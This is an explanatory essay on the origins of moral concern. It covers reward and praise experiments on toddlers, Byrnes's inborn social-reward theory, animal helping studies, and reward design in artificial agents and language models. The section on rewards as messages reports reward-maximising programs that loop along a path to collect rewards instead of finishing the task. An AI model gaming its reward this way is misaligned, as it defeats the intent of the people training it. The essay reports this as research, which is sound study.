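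The two conditions suggest that moral concern is more closely related to sensitivity to unpleasant outcomes than to sensitivity to rewards such as money. Young people with conduct disorder learned less than usual from punishment but normally from reward. People with psychopathy often respond strongly to reward and feel little guilt, while people with depression often respond weakly to reward and feel a lot of guilt. But researchers have rarely studied both groups with the same tasks. Many patients also take antidepressants that change serotonin, which can affect how people respond to unfairness.

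Greater sensitivity to punishment doesn't necessarily make people behave better, either. A depressed mother who blames herself for her son's cancer feels guilty even though she has done nothing wrong and has nothing to put right.

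## What do rewards, praise and explanations do to children's helping?

The adults in the experiments so far had decades in which parents, teachers and friends could have trained them, so we can't tell from their behaviour where their concern for others came from. Toddlers have had much less training. If the external reinforcement account is right, they should help little until adults start rewarding them for it, and more afterwards.

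### Helping before much training

In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put 18-month-olds in a room with an adult who was struggling with a simple task, such as reaching a dropped clothes peg or opening a cabinet with both hands full of magazines. The toddlers readily helped. They were less likely to pick things up when the adult had thrown them down on purpose, so they weren't just fetching objects for fun.

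Simple helping of this kind begins at about 14 months. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) report that toddlers do it without being asked, praised or rewarded. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) adds that they help whether or not anyone is watching, unlike preschoolers and adults. Two-year-olds even fix problems the adult hasn't noticed. If children began helping to win approval, we would expect an audience to matter from the start.

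A 14-month-old has had few chances to earn a reward for helping, but parents often smile at babies who hand them things, and a baby might learn quickly from that. This explanation for early helping is less likely because chimpanzees raised by their own mothers also fetch out-of-reach objects for people.

Some researchers have looked for moral preferences at an even earlier age. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill, with a second character helping it and a third hindering it. The infants preferred the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat this in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the hill scene, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, about what we would expect by chance.

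The preference may be weaker or develop later than the original experiment suggested, or it may not exist. Supporters of the inborn reward account can no longer rely on the hill experiment, but they can still cite the toddlers, who actually helped.

### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), tested what happens when an adult rewards a toddler for helping. A woman at a desk kept dropping things, such as pens and paper balls, and trying unsuccessfully to reach them. In the first phase, when some children helped, she said "For this, you get a cube" and offered them a cube they could drop into a machine that jingled. She thanked and praised others. With the rest, she took the object and carried on without speaking.

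Children who had helped five times moved on to a second phase, in which nobody got a cube or any praise. They now had nine more chances to help, but had to leave an attractive musical toy to do so. There were 12 children in each group:

| Response in the first phase | Helping in the second phase |
|---|---|
| Cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Nothing | 89% |

The children who had earned cubes helped significantly less than either of the other groups. Children who had been praised and children who had received nothing did not differ significantly. Only two children stopped helping altogether, and both had earned cubes. In the first phase, children had needed about six chances to help five times, with or without cubes.

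With 12 children in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Based on the published statistics, the true gap between the cube group and the group that got nothing could plausibly be from about 13 to 59 percentage points. The result also applies only to willing helpers. Of the 54 children who came to the laboratory, 18 never reached the second phase because they clung to a parent, didn't help or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello accept that a reward might benefit a shy or reluctant child.

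A toddler gives up almost nothing by handing back a pen. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested whether rewards also reduce sharing that leaves the child with less. In two studies of 48 children each, a child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, which they both wanted for a game. The apparatus gave the child three marbles and the puppet one, so the child could make things equal by handing one over. Children who did so received a small present, praise or a neutral response, depending on their group.

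The presents then stopped, and the children faced three tests. They could share marbles again, share dice that an adult had handed out unequally, and give the puppet some of their own six stickers. In the first study, children who had received presents shared fewer marbles than the others and no dice. Five of these 16 children kept all their stickers, compared with one of the 32 others.

In the first study, the puppet gave the presents and then refused to give more, so the children may have shared less in retaliation. In the second study, an adult gave the presents and the puppet had no part in it. The effect was weaker. Children who had received presents still shared fewer dice than the others, but the difference for marbles fell just short of significance. They gave as many stickers as the others, though only after more begging from the puppet. Retaliation therefore probably explains some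 of the first result but not all of it.

Ulber and colleagues leave open whether three-year-olds are inclined to share from birth or have learned to share from adults and come to value it for itself, since a present could undermine either kind of motive.

### Why a reward might reduce helping

Psychologists call it the overjustification effect when people who already like an activity become less inclined to do it after someone has rewarded them for it. In the classic demonstration, from 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied preschoolers who enjoyed drawing. Children who drew to get a promised reward drew less afterwards. Those who received the same reward as a surprise drew as much as children who received nothing.

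The update rule doesn't predict this. Suppose helping is worth 0.6 to a child for its own sake, each cube adds 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. After five cubes, the value of helping rises from 0.6 to about 1.27. When the cubes stop, the value falls back towards 0.6 but never below it. The rule therefore predicts that children who had earned cubes would help at least as much as the others, but they helped much less.

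One explanation is that the reward changes how children see their own motive. A girl who gets a balloon for sharing a marble may conclude that she shares for balloons, and see no reason to continue when there are none. Or she may feel that the adult is bribing her, and resent it. A 20-month-old probably does not reason about motives this way. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that very young children may instead come to treat helping as a means to something better.

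Disappointment is a simpler explanation. The first time a child helps and gets no cube, the prediction error in the example above is about −0.67. If the letdown is unpleasant, it could act as a punishment for helping. But the praised toddlers kept helping after the woman fell silent, so this explanation works only if toddlers mind losing cubes much more than losing praise.

Children can also learn something about a task from the reward. Adults rarely pay children to do things they enjoy, so an offer of payment suggests that the task is a chore, or that this adult treats help as something to buy and sell. This would explain why a surprise reward does no harm, since nobody offered it in exchange for help.

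If disappointment explains the effect, it should fade after a few unrewarded tries, whereas a changed view of oneself or of the task could persist. Ulber and colleagues found no recovery within the marble test or the dice test, but each had only three trials. In *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement*, Goswami and Urminsky report that field studies of temporary incentives have not found lasting harm. In their own experiments, which were not about helping, they found a robust drop in engagement immediately after the incentive ended. Nobody tested the toddlers again a week later, so we don't know whether the effect of the cubes lasted.

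### How secure is the effect for helping?

A well-known 1999 meta-analysis by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan supports the general finding that rewards can reduce later motivation. But according to an article from the business school Chicago Booth, the meta-analysis found that praise did not reduce children's later motivation, and neither did unexpected objects or money. Other psychologists dispute how common the harm from rewards is. Most of this research is on puzzles, drawing and similar activities, and far fewer studies are on helping.

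In a 1989 study by Richard Fabes and colleagues, school-age children sorted coloured paper for sick children in hospital, some of them for a reward. When the rewards stopped, the rewarded children helped less, but mainly if their mothers approved of using rewards at home. This suggests that rewards don't always make children less willing to help. Perhaps children who are used to rewards have learned to see them as payment, or are more disappointed when they end.

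Zapata Ramírez (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, and found no such effect. All 18 children who had received a reward helped on all nine later occasions. A drop as large as the original one would have been obvious, but a smaller one might not have shown because the task was so easy that nearly every child helped every time. The experiment also differed from the original in ways that could matter. The children were more than twice as old, the reward was toy money, and the experimenter handed it over after the child had helped instead of holding it out beforehand.

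The evidence that rewards reduce helping in particular comes from a few small experiments, mostly from one research group, and a student's replication failed. The effect is plausible but not well established. There is better evidence that young children help a great deal without rewards, and that rewarding willing children with objects doesn't make them help more after the rewards stop.

Praise has had better results. In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler found that children aged 5 to 8 gave more of their winnings to poor children after an adult had praised the givers for giving or for being helpful people. The external reinforcement account predicts this. But being told "you are a helpful person" may also change how children see themselves, and they may then try to live up to that image.

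### Explaining the harm

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways adults discipline children for bad behaviour. Power assertion means punishing, threatening or taking things away. Love withdrawal means turning cold or ignoring the child. Induction means pointing out what the child has done to someone else, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying".

In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared the discipline that 12- and 13-year-olds received with several measures of their moral development, such as guilt after wrongdoing. Middle-class children whose mothers used more induction and less power assertion tended to score higher. Love withdrawal had little consistent relation to the scores. Among working-class children, the researchers found few links between any kind of discipline and the scores.

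Later studies have often linked explanation with more helping and punishment with less, but most of them only measured what parents already did. Parents find it easier to reason with a considerate child, and may resort to punishment with a child who hits people every day, so the child's behaviour could cause the discipline. Parents who explain may also be warmer or more patient, or may pass on a gentle temperament through their genes. The same weakness affects a 2013 study, cited by Ulber and colleagues, in which toddlers helped and shared more if their parents talked with them about emotions.

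Explanations at home are also seldom calm. In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues had mothers record how they responded when their toddlers hurt someone. The children who most often comforted others or made amends had mothers who explained the harm with strong feeling, and sometimes harshly. Neutral explanations did not have this association. This counts against the idea that children mainly need to be told which cases a rule covers. The mother's anger may have acted as a punishment or shown the child how much the harm mattered.

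Experiments can better separate the effects of explanation and punishment. In the 1960s Ross Parke let young boys handle toys, sounded a loud buzzer when they touched forbidden ones, and then left them alone with the toys. Without an explanation, a louder buzzer was better at keeping the boys away. When the experimenter also gave a reason, such as that the toy might break, the loudness mattered much less. This is good evidence that a reason can partly replace a harsher punishment. But the experiment tested obedience in a laboratory over a few minutes, and the reason had nothing to do with hurting anyone.

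Even if induction does make children kinder, each account of morality can explain why. Saying "Now he's crying" could work by showing a child which act brought on the scolding, which the rats that feared shocks but kept pressing the lever seemed not to know. It could also work by drawing attention to the other child's distress, which children may find unpleasant from birth, or by giving the child a reason that applies to cases no adult has mentioned.

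### Rewards as messages

Punishing and explaining are harder to tell apart if children treat a punishment as a message. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether adults intend punishments as messages. They imagine a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk up a garden path into the house and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way", he will soon reach the door. If he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should keep stepping back and then forward again to earn more, and never go in.

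Suppose the house is four steps away, each correct step earns a biscuit worth 1, and a step back earns nothing. Fido also prefers biscuits sooner, so each step of delay reduces a biscuit's value by 10 per cent. The two plans are then worth:

Walking straight in: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 3.4

Stepping forward and back for ever: 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.3

Fido gets more biscuits by looping than by walking straight to the door. The owner could prevent this by giving a biscuit only at the door, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the gain. Someone who thinks of rewards as incentives should do one of these, at least after seeing the dog go round in circles. But someone who thinks of rewards as messages has no reason to, because each biscuit means "yes, that way", which is correct every time Fido steps forward.

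In the first experiment, 39 adults watched virtual dogs make single moves around a small garden and responded to each move with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave rewards and punishments that would have made walking in at least one loop worthwhile for the dog, based on the participants' own judgements of what dogs prefer. Results were similar when participants could use only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

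Later participants taught a computer program over ten rounds. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated the teacher's responses as evidence of what the teacher wanted. People easily taught the second kind. The reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path, but often went back and forth along it collecting rewards instead of going into the house. Their teachers kept rewarding the same steps anyway. Simulated teachers who saved the large reward for the door succeeded with every program, so the task was possible. The results were similar when people used praise and scolding to teach a virtual four-year-old to stay off a white carpet.

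The teachers may not have noticed the loops, or not have known how to stop them. People who train real dogs can also count on the dog getting tired or wanting to go indoors, and the programs did neither. And 16 of the 39 people in the first experiment followed a strategy that neither theory had predicted, rewarding any step onto the path even in the wrong direction. Still, the teachers kept going when their approach was obviously failing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally teach by setting incentives.

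Learners also seem to look for the message in punishment and praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear meaning to work as well as a painful one. Ho and colleagues describe research in which people reacted badly to praise from a teacher who already knew their ability, presumably because it implied that the teacher had expected little of them.

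If children respond in the same way, adults' rewards and punishments could teach them a great deal about morality without working mainly by reinforcement. A child would treat a frown as more evidence about what the rule is, as in Nichols's theory of how children infer rules. But the teachers in these experiments were adults and most of their pupils were computer programs, so the experiments are better evidence of how adults use rewards than of how children learn from them. The case of B.W., the boy born with an abnormal vmPFC, also suggests that a child can understand what adults want without caring about it.

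## Does human morality rest on inborn social rewards, and can they be copied?

If understanding what others want isn't enough to make people care about it, the concern must have another source. On the inborn reward account, that source is the brain's own reward function. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who has worked out the most detailed version of this account, hopes that knowing how people come to care about one another will help developers build AI that cares about people.

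### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge and builds an understanding of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other bodily needs. Genes lay down this subsystem's circuits, which change little over a lifetime. The circuits produce reward when a hungry person eats and punishment when someone gets hurt.

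Some anatomical evidence fits this division. Asterisk reports that a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A general-purpose learner can reuse the same few components many times, whereas hardwired circuits need specialised components for each function. But a count of cell types doesn't show what those functions are, or whether any of them concern other people's welfare.

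A reward for social events is harder to build than a reward for eating. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and it stings. You learned what you know about Rita, politics and veiled insults during your life, and your cortex stores it in a pattern of connections that no one else has. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent "Rita thinks I'm stupid", so they can't wire those neurons to a punishment circuit. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

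In Byrnes's solution, the brainstem has simple, inborn detectors for things like scuttling movements and faces, and each can trigger a reaction such as alarm. Groups of neurons in the learning subsystem learn to predict these reactions from whatever the cortex is representing. Once a group has learned enough, its prediction can trigger the reaction even when the detector isn't active.

### Why a thought can be punishing

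Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why these predictors are needed. Seeing a big spider is bad, and so is knowing that one is hiding nearby. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a spider, because it makes a characteristic moving pattern on the retina, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding, when the scene may look like an ordinary living room.

A person whose brain had only the detector and the ordinary update rule would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Seeing the spider gives a reward of −1. A hidden spider is similar in many ways, so the person may start by giving it a value of −0.6. But the detector doesn't fire while the spider is out of sight, so the actual reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value shrinks to about −0.20 after five such moments and −0.06 after ten.

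Suppose there is also a predictor that acts before the reward signal. While the person looks at the spider, the predictor learns which thoughts go with the alarm. When the spider crawls behind the sofa, thinking about it still activates the predictor, which triggers a real punishment of, say, −0.6. This matches the punishment the learner predicted, so the prediction error is zero, the value doesn't change, and the person still wants to get rid of the spider.

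This works only if the predictor retains what it has learned while the spider is hidden. Byrnes proposes that the predictor's learning rate falls to zero whenever the person isn't paying attention to what they can see. It would then learn from real spiders and retain that learning however long the person spent imagining them.

Sympathy poses the same problem. A brainstem detector might respond to a crying face, but not to the news that a friend is ill in another country. If the brain generalised only after the reward signal, concern for the friend would fade as quickly as fear of the hidden spider. If a predictor instead feeds into the reward signal, the thought of the friend's illness can stay unpleasant for as long as the illness lasts.

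### From another person's feeling to a reward

The proposed social circuit starts with brainstem detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a human being. These detectors turn on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". A predictor allows thoughts of absent people to turn on the same signal.

Suppose you notice that your friend Ahmed has cut his hand. The signal for another person briefly draws your attention away from your own body, and the sight of the cut activates the idea of pain in your cortex. Another predictor has learned over your lifetime that this idea goes with your own pain, so it now responds to the idea of Ahmed's pain too. The steering subsystem receives this prediction of pain together with that signal, and the combination indicates that someone else is in pain. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require you to imagine being Ahmed.

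Two other quantities determine how you react. One represents how far you regard Ahmed as a friend or an enemy. The other is a brief rise in bodily arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems. In simplified form:

social reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

If friendliness is 1, importance is 0.5 and Ahmed's apparent pleasure is −0.8, the product is −0.4, so his injury is unpleasant for you. If he were an enemy with a friendliness of −1, the product would be +0.4, and you would enjoy his injury.

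Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, sorts the circuit's output into four kinds:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's pleasure and displeasure at a friend's suffering. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend's feeling is about you, so being liked feels good and being blamed feels bad. "Friend" here includes people you admire from a distance. The two rewards involving enemies produce pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a desire to pick fights.

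Byrnes thinks one circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because eye contact activates it so strongly. Someone who looks you in the eye is usually thinking about you, so their smile is probably about you too. If your circuit responds only to strong cues like this, you will mostly learn to seek approval, but if it also responds to weaker cues, such as a voice across the room, you will have more chances to learn compassion. This would explain why some people crave admiration but show little sympathy.

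### Pride, norms and looking away

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that pride arises because thoughts alone can trigger Approval Reward. Imagining a friend admiring what you have done immediately gives you a weaker version of the reward. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. If so, they will come to think of their admired habits as their true selves and their other habits as lapses.

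People follow norms for the same reason, mainly the norms of people they look up to. Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds who copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. This helps explain why norms differ so much between groups, which an inborn list of rules would not do. Because Approval Reward depends on what a person's friends approve of, it can support bad norms as easily as good ones.

Approval Reward may influence people even when nobody is watching. A person tempted to cheat in secret may feel some of the shame of being caught, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may be anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out. Byrnes accepts that this effect could be small. Toddlers help just as readily without an audience, so Sympathy Reward better explains their helping.

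A reader pointed out that Approval Reward doesn't explain how people began to punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already understand punishment as a sign of disapproval. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when two sisters want different food for dinner and only one can have her way. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger signals disapproval. Someone can then win a friend's approval by getting angry at a person who breaks a norm the friend cares about. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy.

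Sympathy Reward can make people ignore suffering as well as relieve it. A friend's misery is unpleasant only while you think about it, so you can feel better by helping or, usually more easily, by thinking about something else. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever face a friend's suffering, and suggests that they are partly drawn by the pleasure of imagining others admiring their compassion. Anxiety and love can also keep their attention on the problem.

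Dehumanisation is another way to escape the discomfort. The circuit responds weakly or not at all if you don't see the sufferer as a person, if you regard them as unimportant, or if you believe they are fine. If you see them as an enemy, their suffering becomes pleasant. A slave owner troubled by the misery of slaves could find relief in any of these beliefs, which gives him a motive to adopt them. On this view, a person can be cruel without lacking sympathy, because sympathy can motivate the beliefs that make cruelty comfortable.

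Even when Sympathy Reward leads someone to help, it favours whatever makes the other person feel better, which may not be what that person wants. On its own, it would favour secretly putting an antidepressant in an unhappy friend's drink. Approval Reward discourages this, because the friend would be furious to find out. Byrnes thinks these two rewards are also the main reason some moral principles seem right when people reflect on them. If so, moral reasoning also depends on inborn rewards, though a person can still reach conclusions that nobody rewarded them for.

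### How much of the theory is established?

Byrnes is confident that the brain has a learning part and a steering part, and fairly confident about the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". Nobody has located the neurons that would represent friends and enemies, though Byrnes suggests they are among the many small, little-studied groups in the hypothalamus. The theory is still changing. A 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives a revised version of the circuit, and in June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

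The theory is hard to test on people. When a reader suggested measuring whether stage fright increases with the number of faces a speaker looks at, Byrnes replied that either result would be equally easy to explain, which means the experiment could not support the theory. A better test would be to trace connections in rodents, starting from neurons that detect another animal and looking for cells that behave like the proposed signal for thinking of another individual.

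The theory fits findings on psychopathy. Byrnes suggests that people with psychopathy have unusually low bodily arousal, which would weaken every reward from the social circuit but leave hunger, for example, at normal strength. This would explain why someone could be keen to win money but indifferent to a victim's pain. However, Byrnes designed the theory with psychopathy in mind, so the fit isn't a successful prediction.

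Byrnes also gives several reasons to think the desire for admiration is inborn. Children show it very early, it seems to exist in every culture, and people want admiration even when it brings them no practical benefit. Most people would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for their career. But temporal difference learning might produce the same desire after years in which approval led to good things.

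Research on pride has similar limits. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, in the World Economic Forum's *How pride actually benefits the greater good* (2018), calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value. Humans evolved in harsh conditions, where they needed others to value them enough to feed them through illness and hunger. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology has likewise proposed that pride motivates people to earn others' respect when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. These researchers used evolutionary theory to reach something like Approval Reward, without relying on Byrnes's circuit. But if people are proudest of what their community values, that could be because they were born to seek its respect or because its praise taught them to.

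### Animals that help

Animal research gives better evidence, because researchers can control an animal's upbringing and interfere with its brain. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and leads mice to socialise more when they are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory found another circuit there that helps control mating. These are inborn social drives, but a desire for company is different from concern for a companion's welfare.

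In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put rats in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Most of the free rats learned to open the tube's door, and they got faster with practice. They rarely opened tubes that were empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube contained chocolate, they opened both and usually left some chocolate for the other rat. Freeing the cagemate acted as a reward, because what followed made the rats more likely to open the door again. The reward may have been the cagemate's relief, but other researchers have argued that it was the chance to play with the cagemate.

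A 2014 follow-up, which Byrnes cites, tested which companions rats would free. They freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. So rats learn from experience whom to help, much as Byrnes proposes that people learn whom to treat as a friend. The effects of an inborn reward can therefore depend heavily on upbringing.

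Rats also help partners that aren't trapped. In a 2015 experiment by Cristina Márquez and colleagues, a rat in a maze could choose between an arm that fed only itself and an arm that also fed its partner. Rats tended to choose the arm that fed both. Byrnes doesn't think the proposed circuit is needed to explain these experiments. A far simpler inborn social reward might be enough. Perhaps rats make a certain squeak when they are happy, and other rats are born finding that squeak rewarding.

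In 2025, Wenjian Sun and colleagues reported that mice try to revive unconscious companions. They sniff and groom the companion, then bite its mouth and pull its tongue, which opens the airway and speeds recovery. They do this more for familiar companions and stop when the companion wakes up. The behaviour depends on neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. A laboratory mouse is unlikely to have learned this behaviour from reward, so it is strong evidence of an inborn response to another animal's condition. But the actions follow a fixed sequence, so they may be more like a reflex than the pursuit of a goal. A reflex needs no reward and wouldn't lead the mouse to look for new ways to help.

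The animal studies therefore support the claim that mammals are born with responses that favour their companions, and that some of these responses can reinforce new actions. They give much less support to the circuit Byrnes proposes, because none of them shows that an animal uses its own feelings to work out another's, or that a single circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval.

### Could people learn empathy and norms without social rewards?

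In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes that empathy arises from the way the brain learns to predict reward, so evolution didn't need to add a special mechanism for it. The brain has to estimate how rewarding new situations will be from their similarity to familiar ones. "I am in pain" and "Ahmed is in pain" are similar, so the dislike of the first should spill over to the second. Evolution could then have strengthened this spillover, or limited it to members of one's own group.

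Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the spillover wouldn't last. Feta and tofu look alike, but someone who loves feta and hates tofu learns to tell them apart after one bite of each. A brain can learn to distinguish its own pain from Ahmed's in the same way, since only its own pain hurts. This is the same problem as the hidden spider, and the update rule supports Byrnes. Empathy would last only if something stopped the brain from correcting the mistake, which is the kind of special mechanism Millidge hoped to do without.

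The reinforcement could also come from other people. One reader argued that kindness is rewarded in nearly every environment, so people never have a reason to unlearn it. This form of the external reinforcement account avoids the objection that decency should fade when rewards stop, because in ordinary life they don't stop altogether. Byrnes answers that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. Byrnes was forbidden to drive as a child, but started driving without hesitation on reaching the legal age. Teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness even while they still depend on them. These examples show that people can adjust to new incentives, but not that kindness stops being rewarded in adulthood. It is harder for the reader's view to explain why people help in secret at a real sacrifice, because no one is there to reward them.

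The main rival explanation for norms is cultural learning. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the common view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules. Heyes suggests that people inherit only general-purpose learning processes, which many other species share, and develop explicit thinking about norms through social interaction in childhood. This view fits mostly with the teaching and reasoning account, and it could explain cultural differences without a special reward for obeying norms.

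Byrnes proposes an inborn liking for approval, not inborn rules, which narrows the disagreement. Children with that liking could learn every particular norm from their culture. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history because they act as reinforcement and punishment. This argument leaves open whether people are born liking approval or learn to like it.

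### Social rewards in artificial agents

Researchers can't remove a child's social rewards to study their effects, but they can build simple artificial agents with and without them. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues added a dislike of inequality to the reward functions of agents in simple video games, using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. These agents managed shared resources better than selfish agents, which overused the resources or failed to maintain them.

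In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) later compared caring about a partner's needs with merely knowing about them. They built a simple world with two agents, only one of which had access to food. At each step, this agent could eat or pass food to its partner. An agent with high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and then stayed low until it ate. The episode ended if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

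The feeding agent's reward was a fall in a number that represents bodily need. The number was about 0.05 when energy was high and 3.00 when it was low, so recovering from low energy was worth about 2.94. In some versions, the researchers added half of the partner's need to the agent's own:

total need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

When the feeding agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing food reduces the partner's need by 2.94, which is worth 1.47 to the feeding agent. Passing also carries a 10 per cent risk that the feeding agent's own energy will drop, an expected loss of about 0.29. Passing is therefore worth about 1.18 in the short run, while eating is worth nothing because the agent is already full. Without the added term, passing would bring only the expected loss of 0.29, so a selfish agent should always eat.

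The agents' learned behaviour matched this arithmetic. Agents whose own need didn't include their partner's almost never shared food, whether or not they could see the partner's energy. When an agent's need did include its partner's, it shared often and kept both alive, even if it couldn't see the partner's energy. Agents that could see it were more selective, giving food when the partner's energy was low. The results were similar when one agent had to carry food along a corridor, and when both moved around a field where either might have an accident and need rescuing.

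In another experiment, the feeding agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression represented by five numbers. It learned how its own expressions matched its own energy, then applied this to its partner. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that the brain uses a predictor trained on its own feelings to detect somebody else's. In the corridor, pairs survived for more than 2,600 steps on average when the agent had a stake in its partner's energy, could observe its partner and had learned to read expressions. They survived for fewer than 1,200 steps when the agent had not learned to read expressions, and fewer than 400 when it could read them but had no stake in its partner's energy.

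Yoshida and Man's experiments show that knowing about a need is not enough to make a reward-maximising agent meet it. They don't show that concern for others arises naturally, because the researchers wrote it into the reward function. The agents also couldn't deceive themselves by looking away or deciding that their partner didn't count, because the reward calculation always had access to the partner's state or expression. If Byrnes is right about people, a more capable learner with some control over its own attention might find ways to do this.

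A separate study of the prisoner's dilemma also distinguished predicting a partner from caring about it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, gave each agent a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

value of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

Each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. An agent that considers only the current round should cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate if λ is above 0.4. With a partner it expects to defect, it should cooperate if λ is above 0.2, because the partner then gets 5 instead of 1 and the agent loses only 1. Such an agent with a λ of 0.5 will therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, getting 0 every round while the partner gets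 5.

The simulations supported this reasoning. Predicting a partner's behaviour did not make agents with a λ of zero cooperate. Pairs in which both agents had a high enough λ cooperated steadily, and planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with partners that returned it. But when one agent had a much higher λ than the other, the more selfish agent exploited its partner. A fixed concern for others is therefore easy to abuse, and people seem to avoid this partly by withdrawing their concern from those who take advantage of it.

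Researchers also usually choose the size of a social reward by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to derive it from human data instead. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and who regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. They defined guilt as the extra unhappiness people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves, and estimated it at 1.118 points.

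They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. When an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payment, the agent lost the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight. If the lottery paid 20 or 4, for example, the average was 12, so a partner who got 4 had a shortfall of 8 and the penalty was about 8.9. The researchers compared this weight with three others:

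| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can help set the size of a social reward, but the evidence for this is very weak. The estimate of 1.118 was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and its standard error was 7.39, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −13 to 16, a range that includes no guilt at all. The units also don't match, because the human figure is in happiness points per bad result, while the agents' weight multiplies an amount of money.

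The comparison with people doesn't make the result convincing. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so chance could explain the small difference between weights of 1 and 1.118. They also used a single overall percentage to judge the agents, on the same kind of task that the weight came from. An agent that ignored its partner and chose at random would pick the safe option 50 per cent of the time, which is closer to the human figure than 45.9 per cent is.

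## What happens when language models are trained by reward to behave well?

Unlike the simulated agents that shared food, a language model has already learned about honesty and cruelty from human writing before it receives any reward. Rewarding good conduct may strengthen tendencies the model already has, and could change its behaviour well beyond what was rewarded. Recent experiments have found these wider effects for both good and bad conduct, though not every time.

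### Rewarding beneficial traits

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI in June 2026, describes an experiment on good conduct. The researchers chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations that would make one of the traits hard to live up to, in twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a user asking about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another citation.

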